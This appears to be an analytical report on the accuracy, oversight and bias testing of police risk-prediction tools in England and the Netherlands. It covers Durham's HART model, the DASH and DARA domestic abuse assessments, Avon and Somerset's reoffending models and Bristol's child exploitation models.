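In the first part of the trial, from 20 September to 9 November 2016, custody officers answered two questions on a screen: whether police in Durham would arrest the suspect again within two years, and whether any of the new offences would be serious. HART made its own forecast, but the system hid it from the officers. If they had seen it, they might have moved their answers towards it, which would have made the comparison with HART unfair.

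Urwin compared 888 pairs of forecasts, all for adults. Officers answered the questions in about 80% of the cases where they should have, so they may have skipped some kinds of suspect.

| Forecast | Officers | HART |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 6% | 15% |
| Moderate risk | 64% | 57% |
| Low risk | 30% | 28% |

The officers and HART agreed in 56% of cases, but both chose "moderate" so often that about 45% would have matched even if the same forecasts had been shuffled among the suspects at random. They agreed on a high-risk forecast for only 14 of the 888 suspects.

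As the trial went on, Oswald and colleagues reported similar figures. Officers' forecasts were moderate 61.4% of the time and agreed with HART's 55.5% of the time. They conclude that officers were uneasy about forecasting high or low risk. Urwin's figures support this for high risk but not for low risk, which officers chose slightly more often than HART did.

A simpler explanation for the disagreement about high risk is that officers and HART used different thresholds. The second question asked officers whether they thought the suspect would commit a serious offence, so an officer who thought the chance was one in three should have answered no. One in three was roughly the rate of serious arrests in HART's high-risk group in 2013. HART classed those people as high risk because its developers had weighted it heavily against false negatives. Even an officer who judged every suspect's chances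 perfectly would therefore have disagreed with many of HART's high-risk forecasts. Some officers may also have avoided the high-risk answer because they feared being wrong, as Urwin suggests, but the forecasts alone cannot show this.

### The results published in 2022

Barnes later compared both sets of forecasts with what happened to people who came into custody between September 2016 and October 2017. Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reported the preliminary results:

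| Measure | HART | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 53.8% | 52.2% |
| Low-risk forecasts that were correct | 78.8% | 66.5% |
| High-risk figure (definition unclear) | 89.8% | 81.2% |

HART's overall lead amounts to 16 more correct forecasts in every 1,000. Thompson does not give the number of cases, so it is hard to tell whether this lead is more than chance. He also does not report whether officers were still making their forecasts without seeing HART's at the end of the period. In 2017 Urwin told the BBC that she expected the force to start using HART to support officers' decisions within two or three months. If some officers saw HART's forecasts before making their own, the later forecasts did not test unaided judgement.

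Thompson describes the high-risk figure of 89.8% as recall, meaning the share of people returning to custody for a serious offence who had been forecast as high risk. This is very unlikely to be right, because officers forecast high risk for only 6.4% of suspects in Urwin's sample. If about 12% of people went on to a serious arrest, as in 2013, the officers' recall could not have been above 54% even if every high-risk forecast was correct. The 89.8% is much closer to the earlier 88%, so it probably also measures the share of the high-risk group whom police arrested again for any offence.

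*AI can predict reoffending, university study finds* (Walker, 2022) gives the same definition in almost the same words. Both articles probably came from one press release, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Barnes was expected to publish a full study that could settle the matter, but it does not seem to have appeared.

The low-risk result is clearer and more favourable to HART. About 21% of the people in its low-risk group reoffended, compared with about 34% of those whom officers considered low risk. HART achieved this using only Durham's own records, while officers could also consult national databases. In five of Urwin's nine case studies, the Police National Computer held warnings, such as for violence or mental illness, that HART could not use.

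Random guessing among three possible answers would be right a third of the time, so 53.8% accuracy is better than chance, although Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* calls it no better than flipping a coin. But if outcomes were similar to those in 2013, always answering "moderate" would have been right in about 48% of cases, and neither HART nor the officers did much better than that. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of a model whose developers chose to accept extra false positives.

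Kent and colleagues cite a review of 31 studies that generally found risk tools more accurate than unstructured human judgement. Durham's results also suggest this, but they do not show whether officers make better decisions when they can see a forecast. Lawrence Sherman, who was involved in HART, planned to test this by showing officers the forecast in a random selection of cases. No results from that experiment seem to have been published.

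### Postcodes and consumer profiles

Two of HART's 34 predictors described where a suspect lived. One was the first part of the postcode. The other came from Mosaic, a marketing product from the credit-reference company Experian that sorts households into types. These included "Asian Heritage" and "Disconnected Youth", with descriptions such as "heavy TV viewers". *A Closer Look at Experian Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Durham* (2018), by the privacy group Big Brother Watch, revealed that Durham police were using Mosaic. The group objected to the stereotypes and to judging suspects by their neighbourhood.

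HART's developers had already identified part of the problem. In a draft of their paper, Oswald and colleagues warned that if police concentrated on high-risk postcodes, they would arrest more people there, and those arrests would become data for the next version of the model. HART was exposed to this risk because it learned from arrests.

The developers told a parliamentary inquiry that a suspect's postcode had "no direct impact" on the result, because the model combined it with all the other predictors. That is true of almost any predictor in a random forest, and the postcode can still do harm. For the suspect with 198 votes for low risk and 196 for moderate, changing two votes would have been enough to change the forecast.

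Urwin found a strong link between postcode and forecast in the 2013 data, but people in some areas may simply have had longer criminal records, so the link does not show how much the postcode itself mattered. The force could have tested this by running the model with and without the two predictors and counting how many forecasts changed, but it does not seem to have published such a test.

In the BBC's *Durham police criticised over 'crude' profiling*, Urwin replied that the force worked with Experian to understand local communities better, and that custody sergeants made the final decision. Experian said it took care over how it described people. Big Brother Watch (2019) found through a freedom of information request that Durham stopped using Mosaic less than three weeks after the criticism. The group credits its own campaign, which may explain the timing, but the developers had already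 said they aimed to remove one of the two postcode predictors.

### Why Durham stopped using HART

Durham stopped using HART in September 2020, according to Thompson, although Fair Trials and Kent et al. say 2021. By then the force had used it to assess 12,200 people, some several times, and had made 3,292 high-risk forecasts. The force said it stopped because constantly refining and refreshing the model to meet the required ethical and legal standards took too many resources.

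This is an awkward end for a tool whose supporters presented it as a way to cope with austerity. In her thesis, Urwin argued that models like HART could reduce demand, and that this was "desperately needed in UK policing". She mentioned the cost of monitoring and updating such models, but neither she nor the force seems to have published an estimate of the costs or savings.

HART needed upkeep to stay accurate. Its overall accuracy was 68.5% in the developers' estimate, 62.8% for cases from 2013 and 53.8% for those from 2016–17. The 2016–17 cases may have differed in other ways, but a model trained on data from 2008 to 2012 was likely to become less accurate as crime and policing changed. Checking it was also slow, because a two-year forecast takes two years to test, so any error rate the force measured was already out of date. Leaving the model as it was would have saved Durham money but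 given officers worse advice.

Most of these costs also stay much the same however often a force uses the model. Fair Trials' figures work out at about 15 assessments a day over four years, which is a small number over which to spread the cost of data specialists, legal advice and regular testing. The Monument Trust, a charity, helped pay to build HART, but a grant to build a model does not cover running it for years afterwards.

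Some of the savings would also have gone to other organisations. Urwin noted that if HART helped the force keep suitable people out of court, the Crown Prosecution Service, the courts and probation would have had less work, and less would have been spent on legal aid. The force would have had to pay for HART's upkeep itself. Its custody officers also had to enter their own forecasts during the trial, and Urwin reports that some were reluctant to add this to their already long list of duties.

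Several forces could share one model and split the cost. But they would need to test it in each area, because a model trained on arrests in County Durham might work less well in London or Bristol.

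## What evidence is there that officers defer to scores?

There is little direct evidence that British officers follow wrong scores without examining them. Durham's trial could not test this, because custody officers made their forecasts without seeing HART's. An experiment with Dutch police suggests that officers trust a recommendation more when it matches what they already think. Officers in England and Wales assess risk most often in domestic abuse cases, and some adjust the assessment to fit their own view.

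Deference means following a score without examining it. When the score is wrong, psychologists call this automation bias, and they have documented it among pilots and hospital staff. Selective adherence means following a score mainly when it matches what the officer already believed. Officers who defer repeat every error the software makes, while those who adhere selectively repeat only the errors they would have made anyway but also reject accurate warnings that surprise them.

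A study of whether officers defer to scores must include some wrong scores, because an officer who follows a correct score may have checked it first. Researchers must also record each officer's view before and after seeing the score, or they cannot tell influence from agreement. They also need a comparison group that reviews each case twice without a score, since people sometimes change their minds just by looking at a case again.

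### An experiment with Dutch police

*‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) describes an online survey sent in May 2021 to about 400 officers through four local police departments in the Netherlands. Of these, 124 completed at least one of three scenarios: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the offenders were escaping, and the officer chose one of two places to go to help seal off the area. A mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two.

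The researchers had already interviewed officers to find out which place they would normally favour. After a cash machine robbery, for example, officers expect the offenders to make for the motorway in a fast car. The survey then varied at random whether the system recommended the place officers would expect or the other one, and whether it gave a one-sentence explanation. Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7, with these average results:

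| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation matches officers' usual judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Recommendation contradicts it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

A matching recommendation raised trust by 0.38 points, about a third of a standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). The explanations had no statistically significant effect. Each extra point of trust raised the odds that an officer would follow the advice by a little over a quarter.

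Selten and colleagues conclude that officers do not blindly trust AI, but follow it when it confirms what they already thought. The results support a weaker version of this. Officers rated even the contradictory advice above 4 on average, the midpoint of the scale, so they did not dismiss it. The link between advice matching an officer's view and the officer following it is also indirect, through trust. If 60% of officers would follow contradictory advice, an extra 0.38 points of trust would raise that to only about 62%.

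The experiment also omits parts of the test described above. Neither place was known to be the wrong choice, so an officer who followed surprising advice was not necessarily making a mistake. The researchers inferred from earlier interviews what officers would normally think, rather than asking each participant for a decision before showing the recommendation. One group saw no recommendation, but the researchers left it out of the analysis because it did not fit their hypotheses.

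A group of officers who got no advice would have helped show how much the advice changed decisions. Suppose 80% of officers choose the motorway without advice, and 60% still choose it when the system recommends the other place. The advice has then changed the decisions of 20 officers in every 100, a quarter of those who would otherwise have chosen the motorway. Someone who saw only the 60% figure would conclude that most officers resisted the AI.

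Selective adherence is most worrying when the belief behind it is a prejudice. Selten and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on public decision-making, which also found no sign of automation bias. In one part of it, people assessing teachers were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. If officers behave the same way, unbiased scores would do little to correct prejudiced decisions, and officers would be least likely to resist a biased score when it matched their own prejudice.

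### Would officers in a busy UK station behave the same way?

The Dutch scenarios were close to ordinary police work, and the participants were real officers. But almost every officer has some idea of where a robber might flee, whereas an offender manager who sees an unfamiliar name on a ranked list may have no opinion of that person before seeing the score. The experiment is therefore more relevant to offenders whom officers already know. In those cases, it supports the concern that a wrongly high score will seem to confirm what the officer already thought.

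Officers in the survey also had no reason to fear the blame that worried Marciniak's chief inspector. That fear could make officers at work defer more, at least to high scores.

Officers' experience with a tool may also affect how much they defer to it. Selten and colleagues point out that automation bias occurs mainly among long-term users of reliable systems, while their own participants saw an unfamiliar system three times at most. Officers who have found a score right 50 times in a row may stop opening the files. But bad experiences can make officers more careful, as they did for the West Midlands interviewee whose list turned out to include prisoners.

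Explanations may have had no effect because the Dutch officers in the survey could read the system's reason but had no case file to compare it with. Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, write that a good explanation should help people decide whether to follow, reject or cross-check a recommendation, and that its usefulness depends on the person, the task and the organisation. Marciniak's interviewees could cross-check, unlike the Dutch officers.

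### The domestic abuse checklist

Domestic abuse provides far more British data, but the assessment works differently. Since 2009, most forces have used DASH, the Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Honour Based Violence checklist. It has 27 questions, which the officer who responds to a call asks the victim. They cover injuries, fear, threats, pregnancy, jealous or controlling behaviour and the abuser's criminal record, among other things. The officer records each answer, adds notes and grades the case:

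- High means that serious harm could happen at any time.
- Medium means that serious harm is unlikely unless circumstances change.
- Standard means that nothing indicates serious harm is likely.

A high grade normally sends the case to a multi-agency risk assessment conference, where local services agree a plan to protect the victim.

A person asks the DASH questions, writes down the answers and chooses the grade, so DASH is not an automated score. Richards (2009) warns in the form, *Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Harassment and Honour Based Violence (DASH, 2009)*, that identifying risk "is not a predictive process". The closest thing to a score is the number of "yes" answers. SafeLives, a domestic abuse charity, recommends that agencies other than the police refer a victim to a conference once there are 14 "yes" answers.

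Myhill, Hohl and Johnson (2023) report in *The ‘officer effect’ in risk assessment for domestic abuse* that some forces adopted the threshold of 14, although police guidance said that DASH had no cut-off scores. They found no published evidence to justify the threshold. The police form also has three more questions than the version for other agencies, all about harm to children, so a threshold of 14 is not quite equivalent on the two forms.

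### Do officers follow the count?

Myhill and colleagues draw on about 580 hours spent with officers in six forces between 2012 and 2020. They write that the threshold sometimes seemed to stifle professional judgement. Some officers called a case "high-medium" and seemed uncomfortable choosing a grade when the answers fell short of the required number. This is the clearest sign of deference in the British domestic abuse research, although it comes from observation and is not quantified.

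Other officers chose a risk grade first and filled in the form to match. One was annoyed that the control room insisted on a DASH checklist for something he did not consider domestic abuse. He said he would fill it in without calling the victim back and "try and make that DASH sound like a low risk". Another pair thought a case was low risk but graded it medium so that the family would get bereavement support. Probation staff had adjusted their risk tools similarly.

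Officers also changed answers without any such plan. One victim said that her partner always had to get his way "or there'd be trouble", and that he had gripped and squeezed her throat. The officer wrote "no" for both controlling behaviour and strangulation. Another officer asked, "he doesn't control you, does he?" Some recorded "no" for questions they had never asked.

Myhill and colleagues analysed all 118,512 checklists that about 3,000 officers in one English force completed between March 2018 and April 2021. They calculated how much of the variation in each answer was linked to which officer filled in the form. The share was 7% for whether the victim was injured, 29% for sexual abuse and 32% for whether the abuser had hurt anyone else. For the total number of "yes" answers, it was 17%. In ordinary surveys, the interviewer typically accounts for 1.5% to 3.2% of the variation.

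Some of the 17% may reflect real differences between cases, because the model did not account for where officers worked or what kinds of incident they attended. But injuries should also vary between areas and shifts, and the officer mattered much less for those. This fits the observations, because officers can usually see an injury, while the answer they get about sexual abuse depends on how they ask.

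The best evidence would be how often officers' grades differ from those implied by the number of "yes" answers on the DASH form. The large studies of DASH compare grades with later harm and do not measure this. Figures in *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases* (Grogger, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) allow a rough check. The paper cites a 2014 inspection in which ten of 28 forces graded fewer than 10% of cases as high risk, while three graded more than 80% as high. If those three had graded cases as high only when there were at least 14 "yes" answers, their average across all forms would have been at least 11.2 (80% of 14). In Greater Manchester, the average was 4.9. Unless victims in those three forces gave very different answers, officers there must have been grading many cases high on other grounds.

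Officers seem to give some answers more weight than others instead of simply counting them. In *Dashing Hopes?*, Turner, Medina and Brown (2019) studied a large metropolitan force and found that grades were most closely linked to whether the victim was frightened and whether the abuse was getting worse.

In the same study, when a form said that the abuser had no criminal history, the force's own records showed one 52% of the time. The officer may have recorded the victim's answer faithfully, since the question asks what she knows. But force policy required officers to check the records, and doing so would have let them correct the answer. These officers accepted the answer without checking it, even though no algorithm was involved.

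### How well did the grades predict further harm?

Whether deference to a checklist matters depends on how good the checklist is. Turner and colleagues examined 41,570 incidents between partners or former partners, using the first known incident for each couple. In 5.6% of cases, the same victim suffered a violent or sexual crime at least as serious as an assault with injury in the following year.

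Officers had graded only 5.7% of the victims who went on to suffer recorded serious harm as high risk, and the rest as medium or standard. Turner and colleagues compared officers' grades with a statistical model using the 27 answers. They used the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen victim who is harmed again ranks above one who is not. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The model scored 0.596, which was better than the officers' 0.544 but still poor.

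The model also shows what is wrong with counting. It estimated a 3.6% chance of serious harm for a victim who answered "no" to everything. Take two victims who each give two "yes" answers and otherwise answer "no":

| "Yes" answers | Effect on the odds | Estimated chance of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Abuser has a criminal history; victim is pregnant or recently had a baby | 1.63 × 1.57 = 2.55 | 8.7% |
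| Conflict over child contact; threats to hurt or kill children | 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 | 1.3% |

Both victims have a count of two, so an officer who followed the count would treat the two cases as equal, but the first victim has nearly seven times the estimated risk. This does not mean that threats to children make a victim safer. Other services may step in when someone reports such threats, and the model predicts only crimes against the same adult victim that reach the police.

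Grogger and colleagues used a different outcome in Greater Manchester. They tested whether officers' grades predicted any reported violence with injury or sexual offence involving the same couple within a year. Such a report followed 11.8% of calls. The grades had an AUC of 0.515, barely better than guessing. The researchers also trained random forests, the type of model behind HART, weighting a missed case about ten times as heavily as a false alarm. The second row of the table is calculated from their published error rates.

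| | Calls flagged as high risk | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers' grades | 8.5% | 11% | 16% |
| Model using two years of criminal history | about 45% | about 69% | about 18% |

The model missed 587 violent repeats in the test data, compared with 1,702 for the officers, mostly because it flagged five times as many calls. That was too many for a force short of officers to treat as emergencies. When Grogger and colleagues made a model flag about as many calls as the officers did, it missed only slightly fewer cases. They suggest using the model as a first screen when a call comes in, followed by a more discriminating assessment of the flagged cases.

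Adding the DASH answers to the criminal histories only reduced the number of missed cases from 587 to 561. Turner, Brown and Medina-Ariza (2022), in *Predicting Domestic Abuse (Fairly) and Police Risk Assessment*, likewise found that the questionnaire added almost nothing to their model's predictions. Their model varied in accuracy between ethnic and socioeconomic groups, but it was more accurate than officers' grades for every group.

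Protecting victims could make officers' grades look less accurate than they were. If officers correctly identify a woman in danger and the conference keeps her safe, her case counts as a false positive in the data. Grogger and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the high-risk cases, and their models performed much the same. Protection also cannot explain the much larger number of victims who were attacked after officers graded them medium or standard risk.

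These results complicate the case for independent judgement. Officers chose the grades themselves, so they were not simply deferring to a bad score, and their grades performed worse than a model using the same answers. Like Kent and colleagues, Grogger and colleagues advise against overriding a model on the basis of information it already uses, but they accept that a credible new threat could justify doing so.

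### DARA and a return to calculated forecasts

*Risk-led policing of domestic abuse and the DASH risk model* (Robinson, Myhill and colleagues, 2016) reviewed DASH in three forces and led the College of Policing to design a replacement. As Myhill and colleagues summarise it, officers applied DASH inconsistently and focused too much on physical assault. The replacement, the Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment (DARA), asks how often particular kinds of abuse happen instead of asking for a "yes" or "no". Its designers wanted to prevent officers from simply adding up the answers.

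Police Professional's *Officers better equipped to spot controlling behaviour* reports that, in a pilot, the proportion of officers who reached the same decision on risk as a domestic abuse expert rose by 38%. That figure is hard to interpret without the starting point, since it could mean a rise from 50% to 69% or from 20% to about 28%. Agreement with an expert also doesn't show that officers predicted later harm accurately. Myhill and colleagues report that officers using DARA recorded controlling behaviour more often, but did not always grade those cases suitably.

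Forces should by now have adopted DARA for frontline officers, or be adopting it, according to the College of Policing's *Risks and vulnerabilities*. Specialist officers can still use DASH for a second assessment. A May 2026 version of the guidance tells frontline officers to decide the level of risk themselves. DARA therefore removes the count that some officers deferred to, and makes the grade depend more on the judgement of officers whose grades under DASH were close to guesswork.

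Hampshire and Thames Valley police developed an algorithmic tool to help officers grade the risk of future harmful incidents, partly because DASH "was not designed as a predictive tool", according to the forces' *DARAT (Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment Tool)*. The tool gives officers a calculated forecast, so they can defer to a score in the strict sense. A force could test whether they do by asking officers to grade the risk before they see the forecast, then recording whether they change the grade.

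### When accepting a "no" can end an investigation

Deference may matter most with the tools in Kent and Norfolk, which predict whether a crime can be solved. If a supervisor accepts a "no", the investigation can end there. A wrong "no" then tends to go unnoticed, because nobody looks for the evidence that would have disproved it. A wrongly high risk score wastes a visit, but the visiting officer may notice the mistake.

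The obvious check is an override rate, the share of the software's decisions that people reverse. But an override rate does not reveal how carefully anyone looked. Suppose the software says "no" to 100 burglaries, of which police could in fact solve ten. Three invented supervisors review them:

| Supervisor | Unsolvable cases reopened (of 90) | Solvable cases reopened (of 10) | Agreement with the software |
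|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every "no" | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Reads the files | 4 | 7 | 89% |
| Reopens cases on a hunch | 10 | 1 | 89% |

The second and third supervisors override the software at the same rate, but one rescues seven solvable cases and the other rescues one. A high agreement rate is just as hard to interpret. If the software were wrong only once in 100 cases, a careful supervisor would agree with it about 99 times, almost as often as one who never opened a file.

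The same problem occurs in domestic abuse cases. In one that Myhill and colleagues observed, a neighbour had reported a man behaving threateningly outside his ex-partner's house. The officer saw no criminal offence, so he did not complete a checklist, although force policy required one. He did not defer to a score, but he did not examine the risk either. Nobody contacted the woman. A few weeks later, she was seriously injured when she jumped from a first-floor window to escape an attack by the same man.

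To tell the careful supervisor from the other two, a force needs to know which "no" decisions were wrong. It could pick some at random, investigate them fully whatever the supervisor decided, and compare the supervisor's decisions with what the detectives found. A sample of 100 cases like those in the table would include only ten solvable burglaries, so the force would need several hundred full investigations to measure deference reliably, and these would take up detective time that the software was supposed to save.

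## How accurate are the scores officers are given?

Deferring to the scores does more harm the more often they are wrong. Avon and Somerset Police gave test results for nine models in reply to a freedom of information request of June 2025. Six estimate what will happen to people, such as whether someone will reoffend or become a victim again. The other three are used to find crimes among incidents that staff recorded as non-crimes.

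### The general reoffending model

For its general reoffending model, the force reported an accuracy of 99.248%, a precision of 75.5% and a recall of 33.9%. Together, these figures determine how many people reoffend and how many the model flags correctly or wrongly. Suppose the model scores 100,000 people and N of them reoffend. It correctly flags 0.339N people and misses 0.661N. Since 24.5% of its flags are wrong, it also flags 0.110N people who do not reoffend, for a total of 0.771N errors. At the reported accuracy, there are 752 errors, so N is about 976.

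| | Reoffend | Do not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 331 | 107 | 438 |
| Not flagged | 645 | 98,917 | 99,562 |
| Total | 976 | 99,024 | 100,000 |

The accuracy figure is almost worthless here, because software that flagged nobody would classify 99.0% of these people correctly and find no reoffenders. By the same measure, the Ministry of Justice's best model of serious violence does worse than flagging nobody. Setchi and colleagues report that it classified 93.5% of men in the test data correctly, but 95.5% of the men they studied committed no serious violence. The model is still useful, because the men it flagged were about four times as likely as average to commit serious violence.

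A precision of 75.5% is impressive when only 1% of people reoffend, but 1% is puzzlingly low. The force seems to score only people it has linked to an offence in the past two years, who should be fairly active offenders. Setchi and colleagues cite a national figure of 27.3% for adult offenders convicted again within a year. The force did not state the forecast period or describe the people tested, so the forecast may cover only a few weeks, or the test may have included many people with old records and no score. If most people on file are inactive, the model could also reach a high precision by flagging people who offend nearly every week, whom local officers already know.

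### A correlation that does not fit

The force also reported the Matthews correlation coefficient, which sums up all four groups in one number. It is 1 if every forecast is right, 0 if the forecasts are no better than chance and −1 if every forecast is wrong. With TP and FP for true and false positives, and TN and FN for true and false negatives, the formula is:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN)]

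For the general reoffending model, that gives:

(331 × 98,917 − 107 × 645) ÷ √(438 × 976 × 99,024 × 99,562) ≈ 0.50

The force reported a coefficient of 0.71, but the coefficient can never be higher than the square root of precision times recall, which here is 0.51. Neither rounding nor a mistake in the accuracy figure can explain the gap. To reach 0.71 with the same precision, the model would need a recall of at least 67%, about twice what the force reported. The four figures therefore cannot all describe one set of results.

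The same calculation for other models gives mixed results:

| Model | Share affected (implied) | Precision | Recall | MCC reported | MCC implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reoffending | 1.0% | 75.5% | 33.9% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Violent reoffending by children | 3.8% | 72.5% | 37.6% | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Violent reoffending by adults | 3.9% | 98.5% | 99.6% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Repeat victims and missing people | 1.3% | 90.4% | 62.8% | 0.90 | 0.75 |

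One possible explanation is that the force took the figures from different tests, since the request asked for both validation and audit results. Another is a mistake in the formula. In eight of the nine models, the reported coefficient is just below the precision, even where a low recall should have made it much lower. This pattern makes a mistake more likely but does not confirm one.

In July 2025 the Information Commissioner, who enforces freedom of information law, ruled that Avon and Somerset Constabulary had broken the law by failing to answer parts of a request about its reoffending model (ICO, *Chief Constable Avon & Somerset Constabulary*, 2025). The requester had asked for data on true and false positives, and the raw counts would settle how accurate the scores are. The force replied that this was "not recorded information" and that it kept only the resulting scores. Software can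 discard the counts after calculating a percentage, but then nobody can check the percentage.

### Near-perfect forecasts of violence

The adult violence figures are hard to believe. Out of 100,000 adults, about 3,860 would commit another violent offence, and the model would flag all but 16 of them while wrongly flagging only about 60 others. The children's model predicts an event that is just as common, but it misses almost two thirds of those who go on to be violent. Adults may be somewhat more predictable than children, but surely not by enough to explain this difference.

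The Ministry of Justice's model gives a rough idea of how accurate such scores can be. On new cases, 18% of the men it flagged went on to commit serious violence. This is harder to predict than violence as police define it, because Setchi and colleagues counted only convictions for serious harm or death, while police include many minor assaults. But even with more than 1,500 variables to choose from, they concluded that such models could never reach perfect precision, because violence depends partly on situations people may or may not encounter.

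The most likely explanation is that the model's predictors included the outcomes it was meant to predict, though this too is an inference. Avon and Somerset Police's *Community Safety App and Early Intervention App* (2025) lists 91 variables for a model of violent reoffending, which count 13 kinds of offence over seven periods, including the last three months. Recent offences are sensible predictors if the outcome comes afterwards. But suppose an analyst tests the model in June, using offences up to June as predictors and any violence between April and June as the outcome. An assault in May would then be both a predictor and an outcome. The model could get excellent test results by picking out people whose violence was already in its data, yet be useless for forecasting violence in July.

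Setchi and colleagues avoided this by using only information from before 1 January 2015 as predictors and only offences after that date as outcomes. The force may have done the same but made another mistake, such as testing the model on the cases used to train it. The adult model may also measure something other than its description suggests. The implied rate of violent reoffending among adults is four times the implied rate of reoffending of any kind, which is impossible for the same people over the same period.

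### What the 2026 investigation found

In June 2026, Liberty Investigates and WIRED published an investigation of the force's programme by Wilding and Burgess, who counted at least 23 models, including ones for burglary, failing to appear in court and going missing. The force released more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 models, covering 2017 to 2024, which the reporters gave to the auditing firm Eticas. Eticas found that most of the models had low precision and that some of their results shifted sharply, which it called not typical of well-governed models in use. The burglary model's precision appeared to be below 10% for more than three years.

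The force replied that it had never deployed the burglary model, and that an automated audit had kept testing it using a "static file" that nobody deleted. If the audit was comparing old predictions with new burglaries, precision would have been poor even if the model had worked well when it was new. The Bristol Cable's *Cops need to come clean on predictive policing of 250,000 people* (2020) described the force's software as assessing people's likelihood of burglary, but the article was an opinion piece whose writer may not have known which models officers could see. The force's explanation is plausible. If it is correct, an audit ran for years on a model nobody used, so the thousands of test results are poor evidence that anyone was reading them.

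A score with low precision can still be useful. If one person in 200 on file will commit a burglary, a list on which one in 12 does so is far better than choosing names at random. Such a list may be good enough to help an officer decide whose file to read, but much too weak to justify a visit to someone's home. The sudden shifts Eticas describes are more worrying, because an officer who learned to trust a model one year could not assume that it worked as well the next.

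The article discloses that Liberty Investigates belongs to the human rights organisation Liberty, which supports John Pegram's legal challenge to the force. Liberty's interest could have affected which results the reporters emphasised, but the numbers came from the force.

Avon and Somerset Police says on its website that a data science ethics group reviews each product. But a spokesperson told Wilding and Burgess that the group had never met, because no model had raised a potential ethical issue. The force also said it was looking for an independent party to review its models.

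### The child exploitation models in Bristol

The fullest account of people working with bad scores comes from child protection. Insight Bristol, a team of council and police staff formed in 2015, built a model to identify children at risk of sexual exploitation. Barnardo's, a children's charity, supplied anonymised data on about 1,000 children known to have suffered sexual abuse, which the model used to identify similar children. Going missing, persistent absence from school and mental health concerns all raised a child's score, and the model also took account of links to suspected victims and abusers. The team added a model for criminal exploitation in 2019. The Bristol Cable reported that social workers used the scores to decide which children to help first, while police used them to look for potential abusers. Safeguarding staff in schools could also see the scores.

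In 2021 the council put the first model's precision at about 80%, with around 450 children flagged. Hurfurt (2021), in *How a police and council database is predicting if your child is at risk*, calculated that about 90 of them may have been wrongly flagged. His article does not explain how the council decided which flags were right, and it gives no recall figure, so the number of children the model missed is unknown.

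A precision of 80% can also be less useful than it sounds. Gary Davies, the former police officer who led the team, told Wilding and Burgess that most of the highest-scoring children already had social workers or family workers. "Most of the output told you what you already knew," he said. Suppose a list has 30 names, 24 of them correct, and staff are already working with 20 of those 24 children. Checking all 30 would find four children who need help and aren't getting it. Finding them may well justify the effort, but most of the checking will feel like a waste of time to a busy worker.

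Police rebuilt the model without the council's data so that it could cover the whole force area, and it got worse. Vulnerable children no longer appeared in the results, and some recent victims of sexual offences scored below burglars. This is probably because a burglar has plenty of police records to count, while a girl's main warning signs may be at school.

In 2023 Social Finance, a non-profit organisation, reviewed the work for Bristol and Somerset councils. Staff told the reviewers that they did not understand the scores and would not rely on them in a meeting. One said they used to go through all 30 names, emailing colleagues and checking details, but "kind of stopped doing that" because it took so long. The reviewers found that the underlying database helped staff respond sooner, but called the risk models its "weakest element". Bristol City Council's public web page *Insight Bristol*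 mentions the review's findings about saved time and better support but leaves out its criticism of the models.

Scrutiny partly worked. The Bristol Cable's *Surveillance isn't safeguarding* (2026) reports that staff who knew the children recognised that the rankings were absurd, and that the council shut down both models in May 2023 as "not fit for operational use". But the failure was unusually easy to see. If precision had fallen from 80% to 60%, a list of 30 would have contained 12 wrong names instead of six, and a worker who checked only a few might not have noticed.

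Even when staff knew that the scores had missed a child, they did not always discuss the case. A member of staff told the reviewers about girls who were victims of criminal exploitation but did not appear in the results: "we don't talk about them cause they don't fit". Staff can in principle raise a case whatever the score, but by this one person's account they did not. Davies argues that the models had little effect because staff neither understood nor valued them. That may be true for the children on the list, but leaving a child off it can also affect whom staff discuss.

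Nobody could find out exactly what had gone wrong, because the source code and the list of variables were missing when Social Finance wanted to test the models. The council and the police also do not seem to have recorded why they stopped using them. With the code and the old data, an analyst could have rerun both versions, compared them and looked for children who dropped off the list when the council's data was no longer included. Because the code is missing, those children may never be identified, and the staff's complaints are the best evidence available.

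### How to test for ethnic bias

In 2016 Avon and Somerset's ethics committee advised the force to make sure its predictive work was free of bias. The force says it uses no protected characteristics, such as ethnicity, in its models. Its "bias check app" compares average scores of white people and people of colour. Eticas called the lack of more detailed tests by ethnicity, gender and social class "a significant omission".

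An invented example shows why averages are not enough. Two groups each contain 1,000 people, including 100 who will reoffend, and the police force flags anyone who scores above 60.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 100 people at 80, 900 at 20 | 200 people at 70, 800 at 15 |
| Average score | 26 | 26 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 60 | 60 |
| Flagged people who do not | 40 | 140 |
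| Precision | 60% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 4.4% | 15.6% |

The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the model flags. The model is 3.5 times as likely to flag a non-reoffender in group B as one in group A, yet the force's check would show no difference between the two groups.

A proper test would compare the false positive rate, recall and precision for each group at the cut-off officers use. It would also separate the ethnic groups combined under "people of colour", since a high rate for one could cancel out a low rate for another. Setchi and colleagues compared false positive rates for Asian, Black, mixed, white and other groups. The differences were within the margin of error after they adjusted for age, other characteristics and how often each group reoffended. These adjustments help to find the cause of a gap, but they can hide its effect. If a model flags more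 people in one group because that group is younger, people in that group still get more visits from the police.

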